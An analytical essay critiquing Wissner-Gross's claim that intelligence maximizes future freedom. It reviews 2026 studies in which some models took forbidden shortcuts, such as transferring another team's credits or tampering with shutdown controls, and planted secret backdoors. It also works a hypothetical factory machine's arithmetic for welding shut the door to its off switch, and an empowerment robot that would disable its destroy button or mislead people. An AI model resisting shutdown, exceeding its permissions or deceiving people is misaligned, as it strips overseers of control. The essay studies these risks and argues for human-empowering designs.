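*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests ten models on seven computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut around it. In one job, a cloud service is about to run out of budget, and the model can request an extension or take another team's credits. In others, the shortcut is to tamper with shutdown controls. Each job had eight versions, and each model did each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus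 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

When the rules forbade the shortcut but the official route worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. In the budget job with the route blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

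One comparison bears directly on the dispute with Wissner-Gross. In two versions the rules allowed the shortcut, but it helped with the job in only one of them. The models took it in about 8 percent of runs when it helped and about half a percent when it didn't. An option-maximizer should still tend to take spare credits or disable an off switch when the job doesn't require it. The models almost never did, as you would expect if they treat options as a means. However, these percentages rest on few cases (about 17 runs against 1), and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that taking a shortcut doesn't reveal why a model took it.

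Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested whether models would take power they did not need. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer. Each model did ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another language model acted as a judge, reading the logs and flagging excesses, such as a model leaving itself a secret way back in. Human reviewers rejected 11 of its 51 flags. To check that the method could detect power-seeking, the researchers also explicitly told one model to seek power, and the judge flagged every one of those runs.

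After correction, the rates ranged from 0 percent for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.6 percent. Gemini's rate may partly reflect confusion, because the model often started on the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it. A threat to terminate models that failed too many tests did not raise the overall rate.

Despite the low rates, the models did not always do as they were told. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of the security alerts with instructions to abandon its task, on the grounds that they were probably fake. Azarm and colleagues counted such refusals separately from power-seeking. They also checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed, and each task lasted at most 25 turns, which left little time for extra power to become useful. Models could not gain anything like near-absolute power in either study,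 so the results provide little evidence about the situation in which Tarsney expects the strongest effect.

Still, if intelligence were a drive to maximize options, we should expect capable models to pick up spare power much more often than this. Wissner-Gross could reply that developers train their models to stay within their permissions, so the tests mostly measure that training. Training does seem to matter. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 prompts to successive versions of the open model OLMo-3. They found power-seeking or deceptive reasoning in 25 percent of answers after its first stage of fine-tuning, 46 percent early in reinforcement learning and 12 percent at the end, although their two AI judges often disagreed. But if developers can train away most of the drive and still have a model that can run a server, then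 the drive is not the same thing as intelligence.

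## Would freedom-seeking machines treat people well?

Wissner-Gross writes that a machine built to maximize its future options should have "great empathy for humans", and he gives three reasons. All three are based on the machine's own freedom, so they would apply even if it weren't fond of anyone.

### Collaboration

His first reason is that understanding our feelings will help machines achieve goals that require our collaboration. This argument has some merit, because people run the power stations, own the land and write the laws, and they tend to withdraw their help from anyone who frightens or cheats them. A machine with a long time horizon would want a good reputation, which would be hard to earn without knowing what upsets people.

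But a machine could understand people without caring about them. A con artist, for example, needs to know what his victim hopes for and fears. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard imagines a company whose AI talks to all its customers through electronic companions. He suggests that the AI might try to make users fall in love with it to gain more influence over them.

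The machine's reason to treat people well also lasts only as long as it needs their help. A merchant who crosses a river by ferry every week benefits from learning the ferryman's moods. Once someone builds a bridge, the merchant has no reason to think about the ferryman, even if he wishes him no harm.

Wissner-Gross was more cautious about this in 2013. When io9 asked how friendly a superintelligence of this kind would be, he said "we don't yet have a universal answer to that". He expected cooperation to emerge where it opened up more futures than competition did. He also pointed to trading programs, which compete with one another for scarce resources and mostly ignore the slower human economy. In the essay, two years later, he is much more confident, but he offers no new result that would explain why.

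### Destruction and the off switch

Wissner-Gross's second reason is that destructive behaviour would be "highly unintelligent", because it is hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom of action. A machine that doesn't yet know what it will need has a reason to leave a forest standing, because it can still cut the forest down next year but can't quickly regrow it. The same reasoning applies especially to people, who are harder to replace than trees and can do many more things.

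The answer depends on whose freedom the machine counts. If it counts only its own, it should avoid destruction that closes off more of its possible futures than it opens, but some destruction opens more than it closes.

A hypothetical factory machine has four options on each turn, one of which is to work with a technician in the control room. That room also contains the machine's off switch, and the technician has a one-in-two chance of using it, so the machine has two options on average. If the machine welds the control-room door shut, it loses the technician's help forever, but nobody can switch it off, so it has three options for certain. Welding the door therefore increases the machine's freedom, even though it is hostile and irreversible.

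By the same arithmetic, a machine with n options gains by giving up one of them whenever this removes a risk of shutdown greater than 1/n. That threshold is 25 percent for a machine with four options and 0.1 percent for one with a thousand, so machines with more freedom would be less willing to leave us an off switch.

Causal path entropy gives a slightly different answer, because uncertainty about the shutdown adds to the variety of possible paths. Suppose the technician decides once, before the first turn. If the machine leaves the door alone, its path entropy over T turns is 1 + T bits, which is one bit for the technician's decision plus half of the 2T bits it would have if it stayed on. If it welds the door, it has about 1.58T bits. A machine that looks one turn ahead should therefore leave the door alone (2 bits against 1.58), but one that looks two turns ahead should weld it (3.17 bits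 against 3). The longer time horizon that gave the machine a reason to care about its reputation also gives it a reason to weld the door.

Some harm is also easy to reverse. Wissner-Gross's second argument gives a machine no reason not to lock everyone in their homes, for example, if it can unlock the doors at any time.

Restricting others can also be useful in itself. In 1980, Hibbard wrote a program for the board game Othello, which improved greatly once he had it count its own available moves minus its opponent's. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves left. Hibbard concludes that an agent with goals will try to reduce its competitors' options as well as increase its own. An option-maximizer doesn't care about winning, so other people's options matter to it only when they affect its own. That still gives it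 a reason to restrict anyone who could switch it off. Wissner-Gross told io9 that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed".

An option-maximizer might still protect itself peacefully. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek situations from which they could carry out many different skills, which is a way of estimating their empowerment. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned early in training to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. Building a house keeps an agent free without harming the enemies. However, the agents' objective gives no weight to the enemies' freedom, so they would have no reason to prefer building to killing if killing worked better.

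Path entropy covers the whole system, including people, so killing someone would remove all the paths that person might have followed. But it doesn't measure control, and a crowd fleeing in all directions could easily score higher than the same people reading in a library.

### Kindness as evidence

The third reason is the strangest, but it has one big advantage over the others, which is that it doesn't require people to be useful. Wissner-Gross writes that even a selfish machine can "rationally increase the posterior likelihood" that it lives in a universe where higher intelligences will treat it well. It does this by treating humans well itself. (A posterior likelihood is a probability that takes new evidence into account.)

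The idea is that the machine's choice whether to be kind to us may be evidence of what higher intelligences are like, even though its kindness can't make them kind. A voter might similarly think that if he votes, his side will probably turn out, because people like him tend to do what he does, even though his vote doesn't cause theirs.

Suppose the machine thinks it is equally likely to live in either of two kinds of universe. In one, 90 percent of intelligences treat their inferiors well, and in the other only 10 percent do. If the machine treats people well and counts this as evidence about which kind it lives in, it should become 90 percent confident that it is the kinder one. The chance that a higher intelligence will treat it well is then 82 percent. If it treats people badly, the chance is 18 percent.

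Kindness to people looks very worthwhile for the machine, but only if it is reasonably likely to meet a higher intelligence. If it estimates a 1 percent chance of ever meeting one, kindness improves its prospects by 0.64 percentage points, so it should give up very little for our sake.

The machine must also think that higher intelligences make such choices in much the same way as it does, though their designs may be quite different. And its choice must give it new evidence. If it is kind only to get good news about the universe, its kindness is mostly evidence that it has come across this argument. The way people treat pigs and chickens is better evidence of how higher intelligences treat lower ones, and it is discouraging.

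Even if all these assumptions hold, philosophers disagree about whether anyone should act on this kind of reasoning. Evidential decision theory recommends the act an agent would most like to learn it had chosen, while causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Kindness to humans has no effect on higher intelligences unless they are watching. If they are, the machine has an ordinary reason to treat people well, at least while it believes it is being watched.

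Wissner-Gross writes that many supporters of animal rights have already recognized the point. Most of them seem to be more worried about the animals.

### Machines that maximize human freedom

Wissner-Gross thinks his safer alternative, a machine that maximizes humanity's freedom instead of its own, would reproduce Asimov's Laws of Robotics as "a happy side effect". Building such a machine is much better than trusting that one that maximizes its own freedom will treat people well, and several research groups have since worked on versions of this approach.

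Under the Three Laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless this breaks the first law, and protect itself unless this breaks either of the first two. Protecting people usually keeps their options open, but obeying them may not. If someone orders a robot to burn the only copy of a manuscript, a machine that maximizes human options should refuse. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing the Three Laws with empowerment, using three quantities: the human's empowerment, the robot's own, and the human's influence over the robot. Their design therefore handled obedience and self-protection separately instead of relying on human freedom to produce them.

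Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested human empowerment on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. When it maximized the person's empowerment, the person reached the goal in every trial. An assistant that tried to guess the goal did worse when any square might be the goal, succeeding in only half the trials that began in the centre of the grid. Sometimes it put a block on the goal by mistake. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. But when the goal-guessing assistant knew that the goal was one of two squares, it succeeded every time and got the person there faster, in 2.6 steps on average instead of 4.8.

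Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried a similar idea with real programmers. They reasoned that an assistant should write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the human. They used a language model to find how far a piece of code continued before it became hard to predict, and trained their assistant to stop there. In a study of 18 people, 14 said they would enjoy using it more than an untrained model that made longer suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Predictability is only a rough stand-in for empowerment, so the study may show only that people like an assistant that stops before the code becomes hard to predict.

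Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could instead train an assistant to empower itself, "which would create a general power-seeking agent". Wissner-Gross expects a machine much like this to be kind.

Even an assistant designed to empower people can go wrong, because options are not much use unless they include something you want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three turns. One assistant lets her go straight to any of the goals. She can reach one of the four on any of the three turns, or never reach one, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits of empowerment. Another assistant blocks all four goals but gives her seven switches that do nothing she cares about. She can flip one switch or none on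 each turn, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. A machine that maximizes her empowerment will therefore give her the switches.

Designers can try to exclude useless options. Ji and colleagues counted only an agent's control over the items it carried, partly because an agent that valued control over its own health might value being able to harm itself. But someone then has to decide which options matter, and maximizing freedom was appealing partly because it didn't require that decision.

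### Whose freedom, and for how long?

An assistant that increases one person's freedom of action may reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

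When the assistant could push and pull nearby boxes, it left the bystander with less empowerment in 56 of 100 layouts. When it could only push them, it did so in 43. In one of these layouts, it moved onto the bystander's destination and stayed there. An assistant that could move any box from a distance reduced the bystander's empowerment in only 31 layouts, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without blocking anyone.

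Yang and colleagues also gave the assistant the power to freeze the bystander for three turns. The assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 layouts, while one that pursued the user's inferred goal reduced it in 96. The researchers suspect the second assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. These counts don't show how much freedom the bystander lost in each layout, but they suggest that maximizing options can be less harmful to bystanders than pursuing a goal.

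The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new objective raised it in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did worse at reaching goals.

Adding people's empowerment together also allows a machine to take one bit from you in order to give two to someone else. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want to prevent this. They measure each person's power by how reliably that person could reach various possible goals, then combine the results with a formula that favours the weakest:

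P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

I is one person's power in bits, the sum covers everyone, and ξ sets how much weight the formula gives to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people can each choose between two outcomes, so each has 1 bit of power. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If one of them loses that choice, that person's term rises from ½ to 1, and P falls below 0 however much power the machine gives the other.

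Each extra person adds to the sum in the formula and lowers P, so a machine that could influence population size would have a reason to prefer fewer people. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed population and acknowledge that larger settings will raise problems of population ethics. Wissner-Gross writes only of the freedom of "humanity". If that means all the paths open to our species, more people would usually mean more paths, and one person's loss of freedom could barely change the total.

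The time horizon matters here too. Yang and colleagues measured empowerment three moves ahead. Over so short a horizon, making a child practise reading only restricts the child, though over twenty years reading opens up far more options than it closes off. We want machines to account for this, but a machine with a long enough horizon could justify almost any restriction in the same way, and its calculations would be hard to check.

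People also give up options on purpose, for example when they marry, have children or make promises. In the earlier example of a hub with three rooms, a machine that maximized your empowerment would try to keep every door open and you in the hub forever. Heitzig and Potham's robot would ask whether you were sure but eventually let you through, because it counts whether people can actually reach their goals. In one of their examples, where the person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, the robot does best to ask for confirmation once. That seems about right for deleting a file, but not enough for an amputation.

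Heitzig and Potham's robot would usually let people pause it, but it would tend to disable a button that destroyed it, because the people who rely on it would lose its help permanently. Asimov's robots, by contrast, would normally have to obey an order to destroy themselves, because his laws rank obedience above self-protection. Heitzig and Potham's robot might also mislead people about one another if this made those people better able to reach their goals. These results suggest that a machine can value human freedom and still refuse to let us get rid of it, though they come from simple models and have not been tested on real people.

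### Safeguards from the markets

Wissner-Gross borrows his other safeguards from financial trading. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too far, and he suggests that these may develop into centralized powers to cut AIs off from the outside world. Today's trading programs don't try to prevent a halt, but his own theory predicts that AIs will resist confinement. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

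He also expected the reporting rules for large traders to grow into licensing and registration for advanced AIs. This was a good guess, since New York has opened registration for large AI developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The state is registering companies, though, not individual machines. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three proposals in Congress, would come closer to licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

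His last proposal is a progressive "intelligence tax" to prevent an "intelligence divide" between people and machines. He observes that trading programs already have an economy of their own, in which they deal mainly with one another in less than half a second. If, as he argues, wealth measures freedom and intelligence is a means of getting it, a tax on wealth would have much the same effect. Governments would also find wealth easier to measure than intelligence. A tax on computing power would charge a wasteful machine more than a clever one, and a tax on test scores would reward companies whose machines did badly on the tests.
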